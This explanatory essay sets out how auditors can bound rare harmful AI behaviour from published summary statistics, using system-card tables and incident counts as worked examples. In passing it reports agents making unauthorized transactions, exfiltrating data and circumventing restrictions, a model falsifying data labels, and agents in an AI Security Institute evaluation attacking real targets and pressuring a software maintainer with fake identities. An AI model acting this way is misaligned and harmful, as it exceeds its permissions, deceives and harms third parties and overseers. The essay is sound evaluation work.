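# What outside auditors can infer about rare harmful AI behaviour from summary statistics

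## The auditor's question and the numbers available to answer it

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that an AI developer runs on a model, usually before release, to find out whether and how often the model behaves harmfully. In the simplest kind, the developer sends the model a prompt, and a person or a second model scores the response. The records of every test, including the prompt, response, score and conditions, are called item-level data. Developers seldom publish these records. Instead, they publish a summary release, which consists of figures such as counts, averages, percentiles or maxima, often in a "system card", the document that accompanies a new model.

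Outsiders have to rely on these figures too. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) describes external audits, in which an independent evaluator contributes to a judgement about whether a model is safe to deploy. The paper considers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, where even a very low rate matters. Auditors' access varies, but one who has only the summary release has the difficult task of using a few figures about tests that mostly went well to estimate how often severe harm will occur once the public is using the model.

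This is hard because evaluations are much smaller than deployments. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million responses will probably not appear in a thousand tests, but it will appear about a thousand times in a billion responses.

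### The example release

Suppose a developer runs 2,000 tests and gives each response a severity score, a number from zero upwards that rises with the harm the response could do. The developer counts any score above 10 as severe harm and publishes the following.

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of tests | 2,000 |
| Mean score | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.69 |
| 90th percentile | 2.30 |
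| 99th percentile | 4.61 |
| Harm threshold | 10 |
| Maximum (fuller version only) | 7.9 |

These invented figures are the example release, and the auditor's question is how often a response from this model scores above 10.

Nothing in the basic version directly answers the auditor's question. The 99th percentile is 4.61, so about 20 of the 2,000 scores were higher than that, but the auditor cannot see how many of those, if any, passed 10. That number is the hidden count. The developer could answer the question by publishing one more figure, such as the maximum. Here the maximum is 7.9, so the auditor would know that the hidden count is zero.

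The auditor still does not know how often the model will exceed 10 in use. A model that does so once in every 10,000 responses would get through 2,000 tests with no severe scores about 82% of the time, and a model that does so once in a million would nearly always get through. Counting severe scores could not reliably distinguish these two models, even with the complete item-level data. The auditor is therefore uncertain both because data were withheld and because there were too few tests. Disclosure would reveal the hidden count, but only more evidence can narrow down the rate. People who work from summary statistics mainly need to know how much of their uncertainty comes from each source.

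### Distributions, tails and samples

The distribution of scores is the share of responses that would fall into each range of severity if the model answered prompts of a given kind forever. The tail is the part of the distribution where scores are high and rare. A percentile, or quantile, is the value below which a stated share of scores falls. The median, for example, is the 50th percentile. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. An exceedance is a score above a chosen threshold.

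The developer has only a sample of 2,000 scores from this distribution. If it sorts them from lowest to highest, the k-th smallest is the k-th order statistic, and the last is the maximum. The sample 99th percentile is about the 1,980th score, and it would change somewhat if the developer ran another 2,000 tests on the same model. The true 99th percentile is a fixed property of the distribution, which the auditor can only infer. Only one score in 10,000 lies above the true 99.99th percentile, so 2,000 tests contain 0.2 such scores on average, and usually none.

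Inferring a distribution from a sample is simplest when the tests are independent draws from that distribution. Knowing one score then does not help predict the next, as with repeated rolls of a single die. Two thousand tests made up of 200 prompts, each worded ten ways, would not be independent, and they would probably carry less information than 2,000 independent tests.

Statisticians express the remaining uncertainty in two ways. The first is an upper confidence bound, a limit computed by a procedure with a known success rate. If the developer repeated the set of tests many times and the auditor recomputed the limit each time, at least 95% of those limits would be at or above the true rate. Some auditors use other levels or put a limit on both sides, but the convention here is 95% and one-sided. The 95% describes the procedure, so it does not entitle the auditor to claim a 95% probability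 that the true rate lies below the one limit computed.

A credible interval does support a claim of that form, but it depends on a prior. The auditor must first write down how probable each possible rate seemed before the tests, then update those probabilities on the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the resulting probability. A colleague who starts from a different prior will get a different interval, and when the tests contain few or no severe events, the choice of prior can matter more than the data.

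### Why an average reveals little about a tail

Take two lists of ten severity scores:

- 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2
- 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 11

Both lists add up to 12, so both have a mean of 1.2. One list has no score above 2, while the other has a score above the harm threshold, offset in the average by low scores elsewhere. If a developer published only the mean, the auditor could not tell the two lists apart.

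The standard deviation does separate these two lists (0.4 against about 3.3), but in a large sample it is much less sensitive to a single changed score. If one of the 2,000 scores in the example release changes from 1 to 12, the mean rises from 1.00 to about 1.006 and the standard deviation from 1.00 to 1.03. The median stays the same, and the 99th percentile shifts by at most one place in the sorted list. An auditor who had both versions might notice the difference, but to an auditor with only one, a standard deviation of 1.03 looks no more alarming than one of 1.00.

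### Four different things an auditor might want to know

"How risky is the model?" can mean at least four things, and evidence about one of them may be nearly worthless for another.

The rate of harm per response, *p*, is the probability that a response to a randomly drawn prompt scores above 10. The auditor is asking about *p* for the example release.

The auditor can instead choose a rarity, say one response in 10,000, and find the severity score that responses exceed only that often. This score is an extreme percentile of severity. An auditor who knew only that two models each exceed a score of 10 once in 10,000 responses would treat them alike, even if one never went beyond 10.5 and the other sometimes reached 500.

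The expected number of harmful responses in deployment is *N* × *p*, where *N* is the number of responses the model will give. If *p* is one in 100,000, a billion responses will include 10,000 harmful ones on average. A rate that looks negligible in a system card can therefore mean many harmful responses. The expected number can exceed 1, unlike the chance of at least one harmful response, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk.

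The worst prompt's elicitation probability concerns single prompts. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that one sampled response to it shows the harmful behaviour. If *e(x)* stands for the elicitation probability of prompt *x*, the rate of harm per response is its average over all prompts:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_x[e(x)]$$

Jones and colleagues define the worst-query risk as the largest value of *e(x)* among the *n* prompts that users send. They also define a behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, to count only prompts that routinely bring out the behaviour.

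Models with the same average rate of harm can also differ greatly in how reliably their worst prompts produce harm. Suppose that model A gives a harmful response to any prompt with probability 1 in 10,000. Model B is harmless on all prompts except one in 10,000, and on those it gives a harmful response every time. Both would produce about 100,000 harmful responses in a billion. But the worst prompt's elicitation probability is 0.0001 for A and 1 for B, and a malicious user who finds one of B's bad prompts can reuse it at will. If each independently drawn prompt gets only one response, as in the example release, no number of tests would distinguish A from B. To tell them apart, the developer would have to sample the same prompt repeatedly. When Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities, they found many prompts with small but non-zero values, including jailbreaks (prompts written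 to get past a model's refusals) that the model refused on most attempts.

A developer that reports no harmful responses in 2,000 tests gives evidence about the rate of harm per response, but there could still be a prompt that reliably produces harm.

### A published table from 2026

Real releases often give less information than the invented one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a table of "misaligned outcomes" in simulated workplace tasks, where the model used applications such as email, messaging and sales tools. OpenAI made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, but left a safe way to complete each one. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction on when the model must ask for the user's approval. The rates for Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were as follows.

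| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
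| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

OpenAI names the kinds of outcome and the two conditions, but alongside the table it gives no number of tasks, no interval, no rule for deciding what counts as an outcome such as service disruption, and no indication of how bad the worst case was. The number of tasks is the most serious omission. A rate of 0.0% means there were no failures if a category has 300 tasks, but with 10,000 tasks, as many as four failures would still round to 0.0%. Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without the confirmation policy and 0.3% with it, and an outsider cannot tell whether the policy made matters slightly worse or whether a single episode explains the whole difference.

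An auditor can infer from the table that OpenAI divided by different numbers of tasks to get Astra's overall rate (3.4%) and its rate of unauthorized transactions (6.8%). With the same denominator, the overall rate could not be lower, because it includes unauthorized transactions. The table does not list the denominators.

OpenAI provides much more detail elsewhere in the same card. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and had an automated monitor grade the results for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%) and none at level 4, against 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135%) for Sol. These results give an auditor a count, a denominator, a scoring rule and, in effect, the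 maximum score. The card also includes counts from outside testers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

Some developers print a margin of error in place of a count. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests through the programming interface. It explains what it scored (whether the response facilitated the requested harm) and what it covered (16 policy areas in seven languages). It does not state beside the table how many prompts it used or what the ± stands for. For independent prompts the usual formula for the margin is

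$$w = z\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

where *r* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of prompts, and *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval or 1 for a single standard error (the typical size of the sampling error). Solving for *n* gives about 3,600 prompts on the 95% reading and about 950 on the other. For Claude Opus 5, in the same table at 96.34% (± 0.16%), the 95% reading implies about 53,000. Either Anthropic tested the two models on very different numbers of prompts or it calculated its margins in some other way, and an outsider cannot find out which from the table.

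This formula also fails where an auditor of rare harm most needs it. When the observed rate is exactly 0% or 100%, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the test left no doubt. The child-safety results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 include a harmless-response rate of 100.00% with no margin and, for another model, a refusal rate of 0.12% (± 0.15%), a range that extends below zero.

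Gaps like these are also common well outside safety testing. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published evaluation results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the paper looked for. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and concluded that reports should specify how developers process, score and aggregate a model's outputs. The paper's one-page summary of the language model OLMo 2 includes a safety score of 80.6 but no metric, because the researchers had none to enter.

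### Ideal conditions

The example release is easier to analyse than any of these because it is constructed so that its tests are independent, its scorer makes no mistakes, and its test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users will send. Jones and colleagues formally assume the last condition in their forecasts.

Real tests depart from all three ideal conditions. One evaluation that Anthropic summarises for Claude Sonnet 5.5 uses 1,350 pairs of requests but only 150 political topics, so results within a topic may well be correlated. Anthropic deliberately grades harmful requests conservatively, and it flagged some responses for their procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use. OpenAI warns that error rates on its hardest prompts do not represent average production traffic. Assuming for now that the ideal conditions hold, an auditor can treat the 2,000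 scores as 2,000 separate pieces of evidence about the model the public will use.

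## Bounding the rate of harm from a reported count

The simplest summary release has two numbers: the developer ran *n* tests, and *k* of the responses were harmful. In the fuller version of the example release, *n* is 2,000 and *k* is zero, and the auditor wants to know how high the true rate, *p*, could still be. (If the developer does not state the count, as in the basic version, the auditor needs other methods, which come later.)

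### When no test shows harm

If a response is harmful with probability *p*, a single test is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests are all clean with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. This probability falls as *p* rises. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 2,000 tests produces a harmful response, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.1497%, or about one response in 670. If the true rate were any higher, a set of 2,000 tests would have no harmful responses less than 5% of the time.

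If *n* tests find no harmful behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact bound satisfies *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, where ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The rule gives 0.15% for 2,000 tests. It is still accurate for 100 tests (3% against an exact 2.95%), but for 10 tests it gives 30% where the exact bound is 26%. For 99% confidence, an auditor can replace the 3 with 4.6.

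The same rule shows how many clean tests a developer needs to support a given claim:

| Claimed upper bound on the rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

To show a rate below one in a million, the developer in the example would have to run 1,500 times as many tests, with no harmful responses. The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far these cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more fatalities per mile than human drivers, whose rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives RAND's answer as 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by the human rate.

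Real AI evaluations can give tighter upper bounds than the example does. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged none at the highest severity level. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.0055%, or one in 18,000.

These bounds depend only on how many responses crossed the threshold, so item-level data would not improve any of them. The individual scores would show how close the other responses came to the threshold, but to infer anything about *p* from that, the auditor would have to assume something about the shape of the score distribution's tail.

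### When some tests show harm

The same reasoning works when *k* is above zero. The auditor looks for the rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer harmful responses falls to 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Each term in the sum is the binomial probability of exactly *i* harmful responses in *n* tests. The solution is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which reduces to the formula above when *k* = 0. It has no simple closed form for larger *k*, but any statistical package can calculate it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

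The table below compares it with a bound from the normal approximation, which gives the usual ± margin. Both are one-sided 95% bounds for 2,000 tests.

| Harmful responses | Observed rate | Clopper-Pearson bound | Normal-approximation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.24% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.31% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.52% | 0.43% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 0.85% | 0.76% |

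An auditor who used the normal approximation after one harmful response would report a bound of 0.13%. This is lower than the 0.15% that the exact method gives after no harmful responses.

The normal approximation fails near zero for two reasons. First, it assumes that observed rates scatter symmetrically around the true rate, but a count cannot go below zero, so the scatter is lopsided for rare events. Second, it estimates the size of the scatter from the observed rate, so a developer that happens to see fewer harmful responses than expected will get both an estimate that is too low and a margin of error that is too small.

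Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, so 2,000 tests contain one harmful response on average. About 37% of the time they will contain none, and the normal-approximation bound will be zero. A bound that should cover the true rate at least 95% of the time therefore covers it only 63% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson bound for 2,000 tests is never lower than 0.15%, so here it always covers the true rate. Because counts are whole numbers, this method usually covers the true rate more often than it has to. For an auditor concerned about severe harm, a bound that is too high is better than one that is too low.

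### A real count: 10 runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a count of this kind in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents, models that work autonomously over many steps, tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

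The observed rate is 8.2%. A two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. The one-sided upper bound is 13.5%.

These figures combine models that behaved very differently. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5.

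| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Observed rate | Exact two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The combined rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If it had run Mythos 5 half as often, the combined rate would probably have been lower, with no change in any model's behaviour. Only the separate rows estimate an individual model's rate, and they are much less precise. The right count is 10 runs, not 19 actions, because one run can contain several actions and the number of actions therefore does not follow a binomial distribution.

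The interval accounts only for sampling error in 122 runs under AISI's conditions, which AISI says do not resemble ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse. It also misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, so that the task wrongly appeared to the agent to be unsolvable within its scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

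The interval has two further problems, even as a description of this evaluation. First, some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent and the interval is probably too narrow. Second, AISI published this count because its security team noticed suspicious traffic, and it is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Evaluations noticed because something went wrong will tend to have higher rates than evaluations in general, and this bias cannot be corrected using only the counts 10 and 122.

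### Starting from a prior belief

An auditor who wants a credible interval instead of a confidence bound needs a prior. The most convenient prior for a rate is a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Updating it on a count takes only addition:

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(a,\,b) \quad\longrightarrow\quad p \mid k, n \sim \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k)$$

The parameters of a beta prior act like counts of harmful and harmless responses the auditor has already seen. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). After 2,000 clean tests it becomes Beta(1, 2001), and 95% of the probability lies below 0.15%. This is almost the same as the confidence bound, because the only difference between the two formulas is that the uniform prior adds one clean test.

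Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more probability close to 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. With the Jeffreys prior, 95% of the probability after 2,000 clean tests lies below 0.10%. The average of the distribution is 0.025%, compared with 0.050% under the uniform prior. The probability that the rate is below one in 1,000 is 86% with the uniform prior and 95% with the Jeffreys prior.

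Before any tests, the uniform prior assigns a probability of only 0.1% to a harm rate below one in 1,000, and the Jeffreys prior assigns about 2%. Neither plausibly describes what an auditor believes about a model trained to refuse harmful requests, though people often choose these priors because they seem neutral.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, have developed conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require a complete prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports. In the simplest version, this is a probability, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some small value, ε. Of all the priors consistent with that statement, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence that the rate is below a target, *t*.

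For clean tests, the worst prior is easy to find. Finding no harm is good news to the extent that safe models would pass the tests more often than unsafe ones. To weaken the news as much as possible, an adversary would make the safe models as failure-prone as the assessor's statement allows, by placing all of the probability θ exactly at ε. The adversary would then place the remaining 1 − θ just above the target, where an unsafe model has the best chance of passing. It would put nothing between ε and *t*, because probability there would count in favour of the claim. The least favourable prior therefore has only two points, and the confidence that remains is:

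$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-t)^n}$$

The example release reports 2,000 clean tests. If ε is one in 10,000 and the target is one in 1,000, a model with a harm rate of ε would pass them all with probability 0.819, and a model at the target rate would do so with probability 0.135. With θ at 0.5, the confidence is 0.819 / (0.819 + 0.135), or about 86%. The results for other values of θ are as follows.

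| Prior probability θ that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Confidence after 2,000 clean tests that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | about 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 86% | about 3,270 |
| 0.9 | 98% | about 830 |

The classical bound needs about 3,000 clean tests for the same target, so the conservative method can require either more or less evidence than the classical one. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars in their 2019 paper. RAND's method required 275 million miles without a fatality. Theirs required 69 million if the assessor was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor was only 10% sure. The two methods address different questions, and only the conservative one takes into account what the assessor knew beforehand.

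Even with unlimited clean testing, the method also cannot support a target below ε, because the assessor has not said how probable such low rates are. For example, an auditor whose initial belief is about a rate of one in 10,000 cannot use the method to support a claim of one in a million.

A single failure can sharply reduce confidence. To allow for failures, Zhao and colleagues add a floor, the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible. Suppose that one of the 2,000 responses had been harmful, with θ still at 0.9. The worst prior now places the safe models at the floor, where a harmful response is least likely. If the floor is one in 100,000, the confidence drops from 98% to 39%. It drops to 6% if the floor is one in a million, and to zero if there is no floor. The same event raises the Clopper-Pearson bound only from 0.15% to 0.24%.

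### Can anyone justify the prior?

Supporters of the method argue that the alternative, specifying a complete prior, is worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a complete prior nearly always contains assumptions that nobody has evidence for. These assumptions would have little effect if data were plentiful, but they can determine the result when there are few or no failures.

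Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, illustrate how much this matters. They asked how many clean tests a program would need before an assessor could be 99% sure that it would handle its next 46 requests without failure. With a uniform prior, the answer was 4,602. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst case for how probability is distributed within each range, the answer rose to 46,861. Assuming the uniform prior's shape within those ranges had therefore cut the required testing by about nine-tenths.

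The assessor still needs a value for θ. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks, finding the share that later turned out to be free of safety faults, and lowering that share somewhat out of caution about the records. For self-driving cars, they place most of their hope in simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They acknowledge that no one can yet prove that the machine-learning software at the core of the car is correct.

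This is a serious problem for auditors of a language model, because the learned component is what they are assessing. They also have no obvious historical record to consult, since outsiders rarely find out the true rate of severe harm for earlier models. A developer's engineers may sincerely believe that θ is 0.9, but an auditor who adopts their figure relies on the judgement that the audit was supposed to check.

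Salako and Muhammad, who developed the method, concede much of this, writing in 2025 that the partial prior will strongly influence the result when reliability targets are very demanding. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) adds that the evidence need not point to a single correct value for the prior confidence. Where different values are defensible, the paper recommends repeating the calculation to see whether the conclusion changes. In the example release it does, since confidence ranges from 40% to 98%.

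They also warn that "conservative" here means only the worst case among priors that use the same evidence and the same statistical model. Fuller evidence can lead to a worse answer. Their example is a classifier that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. An assessor who knows only the total number of failures can be far too optimistic, unless that total is zero, in which case knowing the types would make no difference. In one version of the analysis, a single failure of known type permanently reduces confidence to zero, while an assessor who does not know the type can eventually regain confidence through more tests without failures. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad work through every way the total could divide between the two types and keep the lowest confidence.

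This matters for summary releases, which often give a total without the kinds of harm behind it. Withheld data can then affect a bound even when the developer has published both *k* and *n*. The statistical model is also open to doubt. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independent tests can make such assessments extremely optimistic.

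An auditor can avoid choosing θ by reporting how much the tests change the odds and leaving the prior to the reader. With ε and the target as above, 2,000 clean tests multiply the odds by 0.819 / 0.135, or about 6, whatever θ is. Someone who began with even odds should end at about 6 to 1, and someone who began at 9 to 1 should end at about 54 to 1. By the same calculation, a reader is guaranteed 95% confidence that the example model's rate is below one in 1,000 only if they were at least 76% sure, before seeing any of the tests, that it was no higher than one in 10,000.

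## Judging how uncertain a released percentile is

The basic version of the example release gives percentiles but no count of harmful responses. The highest percentile it gives is the 99th, at 4.61. An auditor can work out from the release alone how often the model really scores above 4.61, which would be exactly 1% of the time if the sample were perfect. Finding where the true 99th percentile lies takes either more data or an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

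### How often the model exceeds the released value

The score 4.61 is the 1,980th of the developer's 2,000 sorted scores, or in general the *k*-th order statistic of *n*. The auditor needs to know what share of the whole distribution lies below it. *Bayesian Quantile Matching Estimation* (Nirwan and Bertschinger, 2020) derives the answer as follows.

1. Give each score a rank, meaning the true share of responses that score at or below it. A score at the true median has a rank of 0.5. Nobody can observe these ranks, but a random response has a rank of at most *u* with probability *u*, for any *u* between 0 and 1. The ranks of independent tests are therefore independent draws from a uniform distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores.
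2. Higher scores have higher ranks, so the *k*-th smallest score also has the *k*-th smallest rank, *U*<sub>(k)</sub>.
3. This rank is at most *u* whenever at least *k* of the *n* ranks are. Each one is with probability *u*, so the binomial formula gives the chance:

$$P(U_{(k)} \le u) = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}$$

4. The derivative with respect to *u* is the probability density. Almost all the terms cancel, which leaves:

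$$n\binom{n-1}{k-1}u^{k-1}(1-u)^{n-k}$$

This expression describes *k* − 1 ranks below *u*, one at *u* and *n* − *k* above it. It is the density of a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1.

For the example release, the distribution is Beta(1980, 21), and its middle 95% runs from 98.46% to 99.35%. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true chance of exceeding 4.61 is therefore about 0.65% to 1.54%. The one-sided upper bound is 1.45%, which is also the Clopper-Pearson bound for 20 harmful responses in 2,000.

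The range does not depend on the shape of the distribution. As with the bounds on a count, item-level data alone would not narrow it, but four times as many tests would roughly halve its width. The derivation assumes that no two scores are equal. If many responses share a score, as on the five-level scale that OpenAI used for its coding tasks, the upper bound still holds, but the true share of responses that score above the released percentile could be below the lower bound.

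### How far off the released value might be

To find the true 99th percentile in units of severity, an auditor has to convert uncertainty about rank into uncertainty about score. The conversion depends on the density of scores near the percentile, *f*, which is the share of responses per unit of severity. Where scores are crowded together, a small error in rank hardly changes the score. Where they are sparse, the same error changes it a lot. Kallehauge (2022), in *Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Extreme Value Theory*, gives the standard result for large samples. If *x<sub>q</sub>* is the true percentile with a share *q* of scores below it, the standard error of the sample percentile is about:

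$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{f(x_q)}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

The three percentiles in the example release fit an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. In that distribution, the density at any score equals the share of responses above it, so the standard errors are easy to calculate.

| Percentile | Released value | Standard error in rank | Density | Standard error in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
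| Median | 0.69 | 1.1 percentage points | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 90th | 2.30 | 0.7 percentage points | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 99th | 4.61 | 0.2 percentage points | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The 99th percentile is the most precise of the three when measured by rank, but it is ten times less precise than the median when measured by score, because few responses fall near it. Nirwan and Bertschinger illustrate the same pattern with 100 samples of 20 draws from a normal distribution, where the high percentiles vary more between samples than the median does. They criticise a common way of fitting distributions to published percentiles because it treats all of them as equally noisy and so underestimates the uncertainty in the tail.

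If the scores are exponentially distributed, a 95% interval for the true 99th percentile is 4.61 ± 0.44, or about 4.2 to 5.0. But the release does not include the density, and a different tail could give the same 4.61. For example, the tail could follow a power law from about that point on, with each doubling of the score cutting the share of responses above it to one-eighth. The density at 4.61 would then be about 0.0065 instead of 0.01, and the standard error would be 0.34 instead of 0.22. With item-level data, the auditor could estimate the density from the spacing of the scores around 4.61.

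### An interval that assumes no shape

*Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles* (Höhle, 2016) uses the binomial distribution to derive an interval for a true percentile that doesn't require knowing the density. Each test scores below the true 99th percentile with probability 0.99. Out of 2,000 tests, 1,980 will do so on average, and the number will be between 1,971 and 1,988 about 96% of the time. When the number is in that range, the 1,971st-lowest score is below the true percentile and the 1,989th-lowest is above it. The interval between those two scores therefore contains the true 99th percentile about 96% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores.

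If the scores are exponential, these two order statistics will typically be about 4.2 and 5.2. The interval extends further above 4.61 than below it because scores thin out towards the top.

The developer has published neither score. A better formula would not solve this for the auditor, because such guarantees have to come from order statistics. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* credits the proof of this to the statistician Herbert Robbins. The auditor therefore has to use the order statistics in the release. The nearest one below 4.61 is the 90th percentile, 2.30, and in the fuller version the nearest one above is the maximum, 7.9. The true 99th percentile almost certainly lies between those two values, but that interval is 5.6 wide, compared with about 1 for the interval the developer could publish. In the basic version the interval has no upper end.

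Most of the uncertainty here comes from data the developer has withheld. The developer could remove that part by publishing two more scores from tests it has already run.

An auditor with only the basic version can still use the released 4.61 as a 95% upper confidence bound on the true 98.5th percentile, because at that confidence level the true share of values above 4.61 is at most 1.45%. The figure is too unreliable to use as an upper bound on the true 99th percentile, since it is at or above that percentile only about 44% of the time. An upper confidence bound on a percentile is also called a tolerance bound, because it limits where a stated share of the population lies. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó, 2026) explains why the two are equivalent.

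### Using the maximum as a bound

The largest score is the simplest one to use as a tolerance bound. It falls below a true percentile only if all *n* scores do, which happens with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*. For the maximum to be a 95% upper bound, this probability has to be 5% or less:

$$q^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln q}$$

The statistician Samuel Wilks published this approach in 1941. The table shows how many tests it requires and how much confidence the example's 2,000 tests provide.

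| True percentile | Tests needed for 95% confidence | Confidence that the maximum of 2,000 tests is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 59 | over 99.99% |
| 99th | 299 | over 99.99% |
| 99.9th | 2,995 | 86% |
| 99.99th | 29,956 | 18% |

These sample sizes nearly match the numbers of clean tests needed to bound a rate of harm, because the equation is the same. The rule of three applies to a threshold chosen in advance, but Wilks's result shows that the auditor can also use the maximum as the threshold after seeing the data. In the fuller version, the rate of scores above 7.9 is therefore at most 0.15%. This is slightly stronger than the earlier conclusion about scores above 10, since it also covers scores between 7.9 and 10.

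Nuclear engineers have used this method since the early 1990s, when the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to the field, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). With 59 runs of a simulation, an engineer can be 95% confident that the largest result is above at least 95% of possible results.

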